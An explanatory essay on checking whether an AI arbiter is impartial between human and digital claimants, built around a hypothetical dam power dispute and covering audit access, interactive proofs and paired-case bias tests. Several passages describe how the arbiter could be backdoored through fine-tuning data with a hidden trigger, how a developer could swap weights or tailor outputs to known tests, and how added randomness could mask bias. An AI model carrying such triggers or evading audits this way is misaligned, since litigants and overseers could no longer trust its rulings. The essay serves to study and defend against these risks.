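# How humans and digital minds could check that an AI arbiter is impartial

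## What has to be checked, and who can see what

An AI arbiter is an AI system that rules on competing claims. Its impartiality is hard to establish when one claimant is human and the other is a digital party, meaning an AI system or uploaded human mind that has, or is said to have, a claim of its own. The human may suspect that the arbiter will favor other software. The digital party may suspect that it will favor humans, since humans built it and trained it largely on human writing. Both want evidence, but one may be able to inspect far more of the arbiter than the other.

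Suppose a dam supplies electricity to a town of 10,000 people and to a data centre that runs 1.2 million digital minds. The town and the data centre each need 20 megawatts. A drought cuts the dam's output from 40 megawatts to 30, and the two sides ask an AI arbiter to divide what is left. These figures are invented, but the ratio of human to digital energy needs comes from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020). The paper considers a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, or one digital mind for 120 months. So if each resident needs 2,000 watts, each digital mind needs about 17.

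Nobody could bring this case today. US law does not treat AI systems as legal persons, and four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have banned AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho's ban, *Personhood Status* (2023), is in the chapter of the Idaho Code on who can be a party to a civil action. The nearest thing to a digital litigant is a type of company that Delaware is considering. An AI agent would run the company, which could sign contracts, own property and be sued, as Stan (2026) reported in *Delaware AIC*, but the party in court would still be the company. On 19 November the proposal was a draft that nobody had introduced in the legislature, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Although the litigants are hypothetical, researchers are already testing methods for checking an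 arbiter on existing models.

### A definition of impartiality that someone could test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) first discusses a purely formal definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert. On this definition, an agent is impartial towards a group, in some respect, if the agent's actions in that respect do not depend at all on which members gain or lose. The definition is useful because people have to name the group and the respect to apply it. An arbiter could be impartial between the town and the data centre over electricity but partial over water. However, a decision can meet the definition and still be wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, a parent who has promised an heirloom to one son tosses a coin to decide who gets it. The toss is impartial, but most people would call it wrong.

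John Stuart Mill's definition of impartiality comes closer to what a litigant wants. For Mill, impartiality as a duty of justice means that only the considerations that ought to influence a case influence it. This is circular, because one must already know which considerations ought to count, and the town and the digital minds may disagree about that.

One way out is to let the parties write the list. An arbiter is then impartial between two parties if its ruling depends only on features of the case that both sides accept as relevant. The town and the digital minds might agree on how many minds each side has, how much power each mind needs, what happens to a mind without power, and what earlier contracts promised. Write *x* for those agreed facts and *z* for everything else, including which claimant is human. Let *R*(*x*, *z*) be the share that the arbiter awards to the first claimant. The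 arbiter is impartial if

*R*(*x*, *z*) = *R*(*x*, *z′*) for every *x*, *z* and *z′*.

A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so testers compare averages over many runs. Rulings that vary around the same average, whoever the claimants are, show random error. If the average moves towards one side when only *z* changes, the arbiter has a directional bias. The paired-case test looks for this bias by putting the same case to the arbiter twice with the parties' identities exchanged.

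The definition covers how an arbiter applies a rule, not whether the rule is good. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Brad Hooker draws this distinction, noting that people can impartially apply a rule that requires partiality, such as one that parents look after their own children. If both sides agree that hospitals get power first, and only humans have hospitals, an arbiter that follows the agreement is impartial. Much of the dispute would therefore be over the list. A criterion such as "can be restored from a backup" does not mention what a mind is made of, but it could be true of every digital claimant and no human one.

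One side may also refuse to negotiate a list at all. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. A town that agreed would not accept the digital minds' welfare as a relevant feature, and no test of the arbiter could resolve that disagreement.

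### Why an equal split is not the test

An arbiter that gave each side 15 megawatts would look fair. Here is what some other simple rules would do with the 30 megawatts.

| Rule | Town | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Half to each side | 15 MW | 15 MW |
| The same wattage for every mind | 0.25 MW | 29.75 MW |
| The most months of life per megawatt | 10 MW | 20 MW |
| The most months of life per megawatt, after the digital minds copy themselves up to 1.8 million | 0 MW | 30 MW |

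An equal share per mind is about 25 watts, which is more than a digital mind can use and about 1% of what a human resident needs. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem with a universal basic income. If digital minds that copy themselves quickly qualify for it, an equal payment would be too small for a human to live on. If the money instead went wherever it did the most good, it would go to whoever costs the least to support, and would buy a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human.

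A digital mind running at a thousand times human speed would have about 83 years of experience in a month, and the parties would have to agree on which of the two numbers counts. After a blackout, a digital mind might resume from a saved state, unlike a patient on a ventilator. On copying, Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what humans would accept for themselves. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit reproduction, so a limit on copying digital minds need not be discriminatory.

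Any row of the table could be the impartial ruling, depending on what the parties agreed. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished equal treatment from treatment as an equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a court that treats defendants equally by jailing every one of them for a year, guilty or innocent. Similarly, an arbiter biased against digital minds might award each side 15 megawatts when the agreed rule gave the digital minds 20, and a party that looked only at the split would miss the bias.

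### Substrate non-discrimination

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that the material a mind runs on is never, or almost never, a relevant feature in itself. Under their principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. A companion principle extends this to beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

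They allow two possible exceptions. On some theories, relationships raise a being's status. Mary Anne Warren holds that babies and pets have a higher status than their own capacities would give them, because of their ties to others. On other theories, a being's status depends partly on what it could easily have been. Shelly Kagan gives a severely cognitively disabled human a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because a very similar process would have produced a human with typical faculties.

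Equal status does not require identical treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give several reasons for treating equals differently: unequal interests at stake, special duties to family and friends, promises, and practical dangers such as someone mass-producing minds to gain political power.

The town could use some of this to argue that its residents belong to a community and the digital minds do not. Shulman and Bostrom anticipate this argument and point out that it would also protect digital minds who work as the community's administrators or assistants and may be closer to the residents than human strangers on the other side of the world are.

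A bigger limitation for testing an arbiter is that the principle applies only to matched pairs. An upload of a resident has a human counterpart, but many digital minds would not, and some might differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. Swapping the identities in a case about such a mind changes more than the substrate, so a different ruling is weaker evidence of bias.

### Three questions about the arbiter

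The kind of AI model that would serve as an arbiter consists mainly of *weights*, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Training* repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that the outputs match examples better or earn higher scores. *Fine-tuning* is further training, usually much shorter, that adapts a finished model to a particular job, such as arbitration. Many models also produce *written reasoning* before they answer. This reasoning is part of the model's output and may leave out things that affected the answer.

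A party that distrusts the arbiter may be worried about any of these:

- Do the arbiter's judgments lean to one side?
- Did anyone make it lean on purpose?
- Is the model that the parties checked the model that rules?

A model that learned from human writing might undervalue digital claims even though nobody planned it, and the digital minds would still lose power. Deliberate tampering can be much harder to detect. Someone able to fine-tune the arbiter could teach it to favour the data centre only in cases that mention this particular dam, and its rulings on ordinary test cases would then show no bias. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates errors from fraud. The lower two of its four proposed audit levels can catch a company's honest mistakes but are less likely to catch intentional deception.

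The model that hears the case has to be the one that was tested, and a developer can replace the weights the night before the hearing. Innocent changes can also make a test out of date. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may change so much in the 20 working days before release that evaluators will have tested a different model from the one the company deploys.

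### Levels of access

How well a party can answer these questions depends on what it can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard vocabulary for kinds of access. With black-box access, a party can send inputs to a model and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the internal activity and the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words. Outside-the-box access is separate from these and covers training records, documentation and the developer's own test results.

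A party that has all of the arbiter's weights still cannot read from them what the developer trained it on, so that information has to be obtained separately. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the same point about training data, though it counts the source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access. Interviews with staff are another source of information, and Brundage and colleagues include them at every level of audit.

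With black-box access, an auditor can have a model judge the same candidate a thousand times with the name changed, which is impossible with a human hiring manager. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats this access as the minimum for an audit, partly because the outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves. But there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can tailor the system's answers to them.

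Brundage and colleagues give rough costs and durations for their levels. The first takes weeks to a few months, relies on black-box access, and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, or $30 to $60 per resident of the town. The second takes months, costs $1 million or more, and includes a check that the audited model is the deployed one. The third gives auditors white-box access over several years, but still would not satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes are very high. Only the fourth, which they call "treaty-grade", is meant to hold up against a well-resourced cheat. Neither the third nor the fourth was feasible in January 2026.

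### Who would have which

The arbiter's developer would have access to everything, including the weights, the training records, and the staff who remember what they did, but it may also have the most to hide.

A government could in principle demand the same, but outside evaluators currently get limited access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it, and suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators sometimes get even less information about a model. In one case, OpenAI assured METR, an outside evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

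The human public would have black-box access at best, plus whatever the developer publishes. Telling the government more does not always help the public. Under Delaware's draft law, many of the records that AI-run companies file with state regulators would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, according to Quinn.

A digital party built on the same model as the arbiter can answer test cases itself and use its answers to predict the arbiter's. The prediction fails if someone has since fine-tuned the arbiter or given it different instructions. Running on the same weights doesn't let the party read them, just as having a brain doesn't give a person a map of its neurons. Learning that the party and the arbiter think alike is also unlikely to reassure the town.

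A digital party built by a rival company would probably get only black-box access, because a developer has commercial reasons to keep a competitor's product away from its weights. Charnock and colleagues note that even output probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

A party that can inspect the arbiter may not understand what it sees. Bostrom and Shulman, writing about treaty bots (AIs that carry out agreements between parties who distrust each other), distinguish a "less savvy" party from a "more savvy" one, and the more savvy party may not be the one with more access. If a court ordered the developer to give the town the arbiter's weights and training records, the town would have full access but perhaps only two engineers. The digital minds, with only black-box access, could each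 write a hundred test cases and analyse 120 million pairs of rulings, if the developer let them send that many. The town could hire auditors, but then it would have to trust them. The digital minds could also have both more expertise and more access, if the data centre's operator hosted the arbiter and let them study its weights. Even if they then produced a correct proof that the arbiter is impartial, a town that could not follow the proof would have to take their word for it.

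## Theory: what a less informed party can verify

A town that could not check a finished arbiter might do better to take part in making one. Bostrom and Shulman suggest two ways the parties to an agreement could come to trust a treaty bot. The parties could build it together, so that both understand how it works. Or the less savvy party could design it, and the more savvy party could inspect it before accepting it.

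### Who builds the arbiter

Building the arbiter together fails if one party can slip in a flaw that the other cannot spot. The flaw could be a Trojan horse (a hidden function) or a weak point to exploit later. Suppose the digital minds are more savvy than the town's two engineers. The two sides fine-tune a model together on 100,000 example disputes, and each supplies half. A few hundred of the digital minds' examples have case files that mention a reservoir, and the data centre wins all of them. Each ruling looks reasonable on its own, so the engineers could read every example and still miss the pattern.

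Now suppose the humans are better informed, because the town has hired the company that trained the arbiter. The digital minds could miss a planted pattern just as easily, and unlike the town's engineers, they can be copied. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone with exact copies of a digital mind could experiment on them to find its weaknesses, then use the same attack on every other copy. A company with a copy of the digital minds' chief inspector could show it thousands of rigged arbiters and deliver one that the copy had approved.

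If the less savvy party designs the arbiter, the party better able to hide something in it has no part in writing it. This fails if the designers cannot build a capable enough system, and Bostrom and Shulman expect that many treaty bots would need at least human-level intelligence. Two engineers could not train such a model from scratch, and if they started from an existing one, they would have to trust whoever trained it.

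The more the parties have already settled, the less capable the arbiter needs to be. If they have agreed to maximize the months of life per megawatt, and agree on all the figures, a short program can award the town 10 megawatts and the digital minds 20. If they have not agreed on what a mind loses while it is off, they need an arbiter that can weigh arguments. A less informed party therefore has reason to keep negotiating over the list of relevant facts, since each point settled makes the arbiter easier to build.

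If the humans were the more savvy side, the digital minds would design the arbiter. They might know how to build one but have no hardware of their own to train it on. Their cheapest option would be to copy one of themselves and instruct the copy to be fair. The copy might be capable enough, but the town would probably reject it as too closely related to the claimants.

Inspection also protects the party that inspects an arbiter better than the party that designed it. If the digital minds find that the town's arbiter gives extra weight to longer submissions, they can accept the arbiter without disclosing this and then write long submissions to benefit from it.

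### Chains of trust

Most residents of the town will never inspect anything, and Bostrom and Shulman doubt that the public would believe an AI just because the experts who built it had verified it. They suggest that chains of trust could help. Each person trusts some authority, each authority can verify that some AI is honest and objective, and these AIs agree with one another. The town might trust a state university, and the digital minds a laboratory that studies digital welfare. If each institution verified a different AI, and both AIs found that the arbiter had applied the agreed rule correctly, neither side would need to trust the other's experts.

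Bostrom and Shulman have factual disagreements in mind, such as whether someone has breached a treaty. Whether a ruling followed an agreed rule is often a factual question too, but whether the rule was fair usually isn't.

An honest authority may still lack the competence to judge a claim, and so may any AI the university uses to do the checking. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), which has language models question one another's answers, an AI verifier near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones. People may also abandon an authority when they dislike its answer. Bostrom and Shulman expect this where AIs contradict religious or political beliefs. They also note that partisans have more reason to support a neutral process before they know who will win, so the town and the data centre should choose their authorities before the drought.

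Agreement between AIs is also weak evidence if they make the same errors. Suppose each of three AIs has a 10% chance of missing a bias in the arbiter. All three will miss it 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies of one model, in which case the second and third add nothing. Models from different companies fall in between, because they learned from much of the same human writing. If that writing led all three to undervalue digital minds' claims, they could agree that an arbiter with the same bias was impartial. Authorities can also make the same errors, for instance if the university and the laboratory rely on the same published test cases.

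### Questioning a stronger party

An *interactive proof* lets a weak party check a strong party's claim by asking it questions. Computer scientists call the weak party the verifier and the strong party the prover. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), gives an example with a wizard, Merlin, as the prover and King Arthur as the verifier. Merlin claims that two networks of 10,000 points really differ, and are not the same network with the points relabelled. Arthur has no practical way to work this out, but he can do the following:

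1. He secretly picks one of the networks at random.
2. He shuffles the labels on its points and sends Merlin the result.
3. Merlin has to name the network that Arthur started from.
4. They repeat this as often as Arthur likes.

If the networks differ, Merlin can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one it came from, so he can only guess. He has a 1/2 chance of passing one round and a 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> chance of passing *k* rounds, which is less than one in a million after 20.

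The exchange has the two properties that define an interactive proof. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim will very probably convince the verifier. *Soundness* means that no prover, however powerful, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim. Soundness here requires that Merlin can't see which network Arthur picked. If the town ran its questions from a computer inside the data centre, the digital minds might be able to see them in advance. Arthur can't use the record of the exchange to convince anyone else, because he knew all the answers and could have made the record up, so each party that wants assurance has to ask its own questions.

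The theory makes generous assumptions about the verifier. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the classical version assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, and earlier guarantees for people questioning language models assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds. If the town's engineers have the same blind spot in every round, they are no more likely to catch an error hidden there in 20 rounds than in one.

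*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to trained models. In its example, a client pays a company to train a model. The company could prove cryptographically that it ran the promised computation, but the model might still be bad because the data were skewed or the training went poorly. The paper therefore looks for proofs that the model's error is close to the lowest achievable with models of its type. In one method, the client asks the company to look up the answers to many questions, including some the client can already answer, so the company is likely to get caught if it lies.

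How much work this saves depends on the problem. For one family of problems, Goldwasser and colleagues show that learning a good model takes about *d* examples, where *d* measures how complicated the family is, but checking one takes about √*d*. If *d* is 10,000, checking takes roughly 100 examples and learning takes roughly 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For another family, checking takes about as many examples as learning.

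Experiments with neural networks have had more modest results. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) had GPT-4o-mini judge whether programs were correct, with the stronger GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a subtle bug. The best protocols improved the weaker model's accuracy by around 11% over training it alone, but the training also partly teaches the stronger model to mislead the weaker one. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the strong theoretical results do not carry over to machine-learning systems, and that nobody should treat these methods as a guarantee of safety.

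The dam dispute has one advantage over Arthur's situation because it has two provers who want opposite things. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies how a weak referee can use two rival provers, one of them honest, to choose the more accurate of two models. In a simple version, the referee draws random cases and asks both provers for the models' answers and the correct ones. If the provers disagree on any of these, the referee checks one disputed value itself and then relies on the prover who was right about it.

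A judge could settle disagreements about how the arbiter rules in the same way. The town and the digital minds would each run the judge's cases through the arbiter, with its randomness fixed so that the same input always gives the same ruling. If their reports differed, the judge would rerun one of the cases on which they disagreed. The town would not need to match the digital minds' skill, since each side only has to run the arbiter and report its rulings. Skill matters more when the two sides argue about what the rulings mean. In debate, two AIs argue opposing positions before a weaker judge. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that this method assumes that the AIs are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

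### Why impartiality is harder to prove than accuracy

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an interactive proof can verify a claim such as "the arbiter's error rate is below 1%", with the model's owner doing most of the work. In the simplest version, the owner runs perhaps 10,000 random cases and reports every result before the auditor chooses a few hundred to rerun. If the owner falsified 1% of the results, 300 random checks would find at least one false entry 95% of the time. Estimating a rate to within a margin *g* takes work proportional to 1/*g*² from the owner but only 1/*g* from the auditor.

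This would suit a town with little money, since it could let the digital minds run the tests and then recheck a small sample itself with black-box access. The earlier paper *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) presents an interactive fairness test that also needs only black-box access. If an agreed computer program generates the cases, a lottery draw can select them after the owner has fixed the model, so nobody can pick convenient ones.

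The method can also cover a paired-case test. Couteau and colleagues include claims about how often a model's output changes when someone alters the input in a permitted way, and swapping the parties' identities could count as one such alteration. The digital minds could then prove to the town that swapping identities changes the ruling in fewer than 1% of cases of a certain kind. That would be useful evidence, but it is a weaker claim than "the arbiter is impartial".

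Testers need the correct answers to measure an error rate, but not to run a paired-case test. For that test, the parties have to agree on what the exchange may change. If a resident trades places with a digital mind that has a backup, for example, they must decide whether the resident gets a backup too. They must also choose whether to measure unequal treatment by the difference between success rates or by their ratio. Suppose the arbiter grants 2% of emergency requests from digital minds and 1% of those from humans. The difference is one percentage point, but digital minds succeed twice as often. With rates of 51% and 50%, the difference is the same, but the ratio is almost even. Couteau and colleagues leave this choice open because it is a question of values.

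The method also allows for an owner and an auditor who score the same output differently, but the proof is then less precise. If for 3% of rulings the town and the digital minds disagreed about whether the ruling was biased, the method could reliably reject a false claim about the rate of biased rulings only if the claim was off by more than 6 percentage points.

A definition of impartiality that covers every case is even harder to prove, because these proofs concern averages over a particular mix of cases. Suppose the mix in the test differs slightly from the mix the arbiter will hear, so that no type of case is more than 1 percentage point more common in one than in the other. A rate measured over all cases can then be off by at most 1 point. But for a group that makes up 5% of the test cases, such as uploads, Couteau and colleagues give a bound of 50 points, which is almost no guarantee.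 Any change to the model also requires a new proof.

A litigant mostly cares about one case. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to prove each of its answers to a fixed checking program. No model can get the program to accept a wrong answer, except with small probability. The task was to find the largest number that divides two given numbers, and such answers are easy to check. For example, 6 is the largest common divisor of 12 and 18 because it divides both, and any common divisor must also divide their difference, which is 6. An arbiter that applied an agreed formula to agreed facts could prove its rulings in a similar way.

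A ruling that depends on judgment is different. Chen and colleagues construct proofs for computations in which some steps consult a source whose workings nobody can inspect, such as a human expert. One of their methods lets the verifier spot-check the expert's answers, but it works only if a few wrong answers would not change the result. They cite an earlier proof that no method works for every computation of this kind. A few misjudgments would barely change a bias rate averaged over 10,000 cases. But the dam ruling might depend entirely on whether a digital mind that stops for three months and then resumes has lost anything. The town would then have to examine that judgment, and checking a random sample of the other steps would not help.

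### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose a party runs *n* independent tests and the arbiter passes them all. If the arbiter would fail a fraction *p* of such tests, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

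Rival provers can't remove the need for many tests. Canetti and colleagues prove that a referee who learns the correct answers only from random examples needs at least 1/*η* examples to choose between two models with an error of at most *η*. For an error of 0.1%, that means at least 1,000 examples.

A set of 3,000 random tests would probably miss a bias that affects 1 case in 10,000. The chance that none of the tests includes an affected case is 0.9999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 74%. Finding the bias with 95% probability would take about 30,000 tests.

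Even one case in 10,000 could matter, because the rare cases could be the largest. Suppose the arbiter hears 9,999 disputes over one kilowatt each, plus the dispute over the dam's 30 megawatts. The dam case is 0.01% of the caseload but about 75% of the power. Testers can allow for this by drawing cases in proportion to what is at stake, so that large disputes come up most often in the test.

That helps only if the bias depends on the size of the case. A planted bias could instead depend on an odd phrase that the data centre's lawyers plan to use in their filing. The 3/*n* bound assumes that the tests are independent draws from the cases the arbiter will actually hear, and a test set without that phrase violates this assumption. The digital minds' 120 million pairs would nominally give a bound of 1 in 40 million but could still miss the bias completely.

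A party with white-box access may still be unable to find such a trigger without guessing the phrase. Cryptographic theory shows that some planted behaviours can be infeasible to detect, and Bostrom and Shulman expect that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

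## Tests on hypothetical cases

A bias that affects ordinary disputes is much easier to find than a planted trigger. A party with black-box access can look for such a bias by inventing disputes and submitting them to the arbiter.

### The paired-case test

Suppose a spare generator can power one of two workshops. Claimant A booked it first, and claimant B has more orders to fill. One claimant is human and the other is a digital mind. To test the arbiter on this dispute, a party would do the following:

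1. Write a case file that states every fact the two sides have agreed is relevant.
2. Make a second copy in which A and B exchange the labels "human" and "digital mind", and change nothing else.
3. Toss a coin to decide whether the file describes A or B first, and keep that order in both copies.
4. Submit each copy in a new conversation, so that the arbiter cannot compare them.
5. Repeat this with many other disputes, and count the pairs in which the same side, human or digital, wins both copies.

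One test gives the arbiter two copies of a dispute in which workshops A and B both claim a generator. A human runs A and a digital mind runs B in the first copy, and they trade places in the second. All the other facts are agreed and stay the same. An arbiter that considers only those facts will choose the same workshop both times, so the human will win one copy and the digital mind will win the other. If the digital mind wins both, knowing which party was digital may have changed the arbiter's ruling.

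The coin toss decides which party is described first because some models favour a party for its position in the file. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had 20 set-ups of AI models judge real legal disputes. Eight of the set-ups significantly favoured either the party described first or the party described second. If testers always described the human first, a model that favoured the first party would seem to favour humans.

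Random error can also make the same side win twice. Suppose an impartial arbiter departs from its usual ruling 7% of the time. In 400 pairs, the same side will win both copies about 52 times, but the errors should help each side about equally, so the expected split is 26 to 26. A large number of such pairs therefore shows that the arbiter is inconsistent, but not that it favors one side unless the split is uneven.

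Now suppose a tester runs 400 pairs. In 52 of them, the same side wins both copies, the digital side in 36 and the human side in 16. Each side wins once in the other 348 pairs, so the digital side wins 420 of the 800 rulings (52.5%) and the human side wins 380 (47.5%). If the arbiter were impartial, each of the 52 pairs would be equally likely to go to either side. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 36 to 16, in either direction, would then be about 0.008, so the town would have good reason to object to this arbiter.

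This calculation treats the pairs as independent. Four hundred rewordings of ten disputes would be much weaker evidence than 400 different disputes.

A test with 400 pairs would detect a true gap of 5 points about 80% of the time. Detecting a 1-point gap as reliably, with the same amount of random error, would take about 10,000 pairs, so an even split in 400 pairs does not rule out a small bias. When the arbiter divides a resource instead of naming a winner, testers can compare the megawatts it awards to the same claimant under each label. This comparison also detects biases too small to change who wins.

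### Testing by betting

The figure of 0.008 is valid only if the tester chose to run 400 pairs before seeing any results. A tester who instead checks the results ten times at even intervals, and stops as soon as they look significant at the 5% level, will wrongly accuse an impartial arbiter about 19% of the time. The town and the digital minds would each have reason to suspect the other of doing this.

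*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that anyone can stop at any time. To apply this test to paired cases, a sceptic starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the arbiter favours the digital side. Before each pair, the sceptic chooses what fraction of the money to stake. If the digital side wins both copies, the money is multiplied by (1 + stake), and if the human side wins both, by (1 − stake). If each side wins once, the amount stays the same.

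This bet makes no money on average if the arbiter is impartial. With a stake of 0.3, the sceptic's dollar is equally likely to become $1.30 or $0.70. Ville's inequality limits the chance of *ever* reaching $20 in such a game to at most 1 in 20. The sceptic can therefore reject impartiality at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches $20, however often anyone has looked at the results.

In the example, a sceptic who staked 0.3 every time would finish with

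1.3<sup>36</sup> × 0.7<sup>16</sup> ≈ 42 dollars.

That sceptic guessed the direction of the bias correctly. Someone with no idea of the direction could bet half a dollar on each side. The bet on the wrong side would end up almost worthless, so the two together would come to about $21, roughly half of what the sceptic ended with, which is still enough to reject impartiality.

The size of the stake matters. A sceptic who staked 0.9 on the right side would have finished with about a ten-thousandth of a cent, because the 16 losses would have wiped out the gains. Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake after each result, so the sceptic doesn't need to guess how large the bias is.

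This suits parties who distrust each other, because neither has to worry about when the other will stop. The town can stop when its money runs out, and the digital minds can then add more pairs to the same record. The parties could also keep the bet running after the arbiter starts work. Chugg and colleagues extend the method to models that change during an audit, such as when a developer retrains them.

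Betting gives weaker evidence than the test with a fixed number of pairs does from the same data. A final wealth of $21 guarantees only that an impartial arbiter would have done this badly less than about 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the fixed test. Betting also doesn't protect against someone who hides results. If the digital minds ran 100,000 pairs and submitted only the ones that suited them, the result would be meaningless, so both sides should register each pair before the arbiter rules on it.

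### Deciding how much bias to tolerate

A sceptic who bets that the arbiter is biased and fails to make money has not shown that it is impartial. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a method that can clear a model as well as reject it. The auditor first sets a tolerance, such as a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups' success rates. After each query, the auditor finds the best explanation of the results with a gap within the tolerance and the best explanation with a gap outside it. The audit ends when one explanation fits much better than the other. If the auditor reaches the query limit first, the result is inconclusive.

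The tolerance can decide the outcome. In the example of 400 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.5 to 8.5 points. The arbiter would fail with a tolerance of 1 point and pass with one of 10. With a tolerance of 5, the parties would have to keep testing, perhaps for a long time. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that models close to the tolerance often gave inconclusive results within realistic budgets. The parties should therefore agree on what an inconclusive result means before they start. If the arbiter keeps its job by default, the side it favours has an incentive to limit the number of queries.

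Pitsiorlas and colleagues also studied how much it helps an auditor to see a model's numerical scores as well as its decisions. Scores could greatly reduce the number of queries needed to compare two groups' approval rates. They helped less when the gap between those rates was near the tolerance, or when the audit covered only people who should have been approved. A gap in scores also need not produce a gap in decisions. An arbiter might be 90% confident in a digital mind's claim and 70% confident in an identical human claim, and grant both. This wouldn't prove that digital minds win more often, although the town might reasonably worry about closer cases.

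These experiments used simple yes-or-no classifiers, not language models, and the stopping thresholds are practical settings without the exact guarantee that betting provides.

### What happened when models sentenced defendants

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language models on sentencing. They took 1,100 criminal judgments from China and listed 65 facts that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. They then rewrote the text that mentioned each fact, producing 177,100 versions of the case files, and asked the models for prison terms.

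Some of these facts can matter legally. A defendant's occupation can be relevant to a charge of accepting bribes, for example, so Hu and colleagues left out such crimes when they tested the effect of occupation.

Hu and colleagues measured inconsistency by how often changing one of the facts changed the sentence. To measure directional bias, they compared each case with its own altered versions and checked whether the sentences moved one way on average. They made 96 of these comparisons for each model, and about 5 would look significant at the 5% level by chance. They therefore called a model biased overall only if it had more significant results than chance would explain. A town that tested dozens of irrelevant facts would need the same precaution.

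In the main experiment, 15 models ran at a temperature of 0, which makes their answers least random. On average, altering an irrelevant fact changed the sentence in more than 15% of judgments, and 14 of the 15 models showed significant bias overall. The defendant's wealth was a common cause, and the victim's age almost never was. When a defendant's sex mattered, models were generally more lenient towards women.

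Hu and colleagues also checked whether the models' errors were larger for some groups than for others. Suppose a court sentenced a man and a woman to 150 months each, and a model gives the man 100 months and the woman 200. The model is biased, but its errors are equally large for both. Fourteen of the 15 models failed this check too. The check requires real court sentences for comparison, so nobody could run it on disputes between humans and digital minds, which no court has heard.

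Surprisingly, the more inconsistent models had fewer detectable biases. Raising the temperature also reduced the number of significant biases, probably because random variation hid them. A developer could therefore make a biased arbiter look fairer by making it more erratic. To prevent this, the parties should agree on a temperature and use it in both the tests and the hearing.

Models whose sentences were closer to those of real courts also tended to be more biased. They may have learned the courts' own biases, such as harsher sentences for people with rural household registration. But some models also responded to facts that Chinese judgments rarely mention, such as sexual orientation. So a model may not treat digital litigants neutrally, even though past judgments don't include any. Hu and colleagues did not test whether models treat human and digital parties differently, but other experiments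 have looked for this kind of bias.

Most of these models were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The models' sentences were also inaccurate, differing from the real ones by more than five years on average. Still, newer and larger models in the sample were not significantly less biased, and neither was a DeepSeek model that did reason.

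### Published tests that outsiders can rerun

AI developers already publish similar tests for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might consist of a request to argue for a Democratic healthcare policy and a request to argue for a Republican one. A grading model judges whether the two responses are equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 Maverick in 66%.

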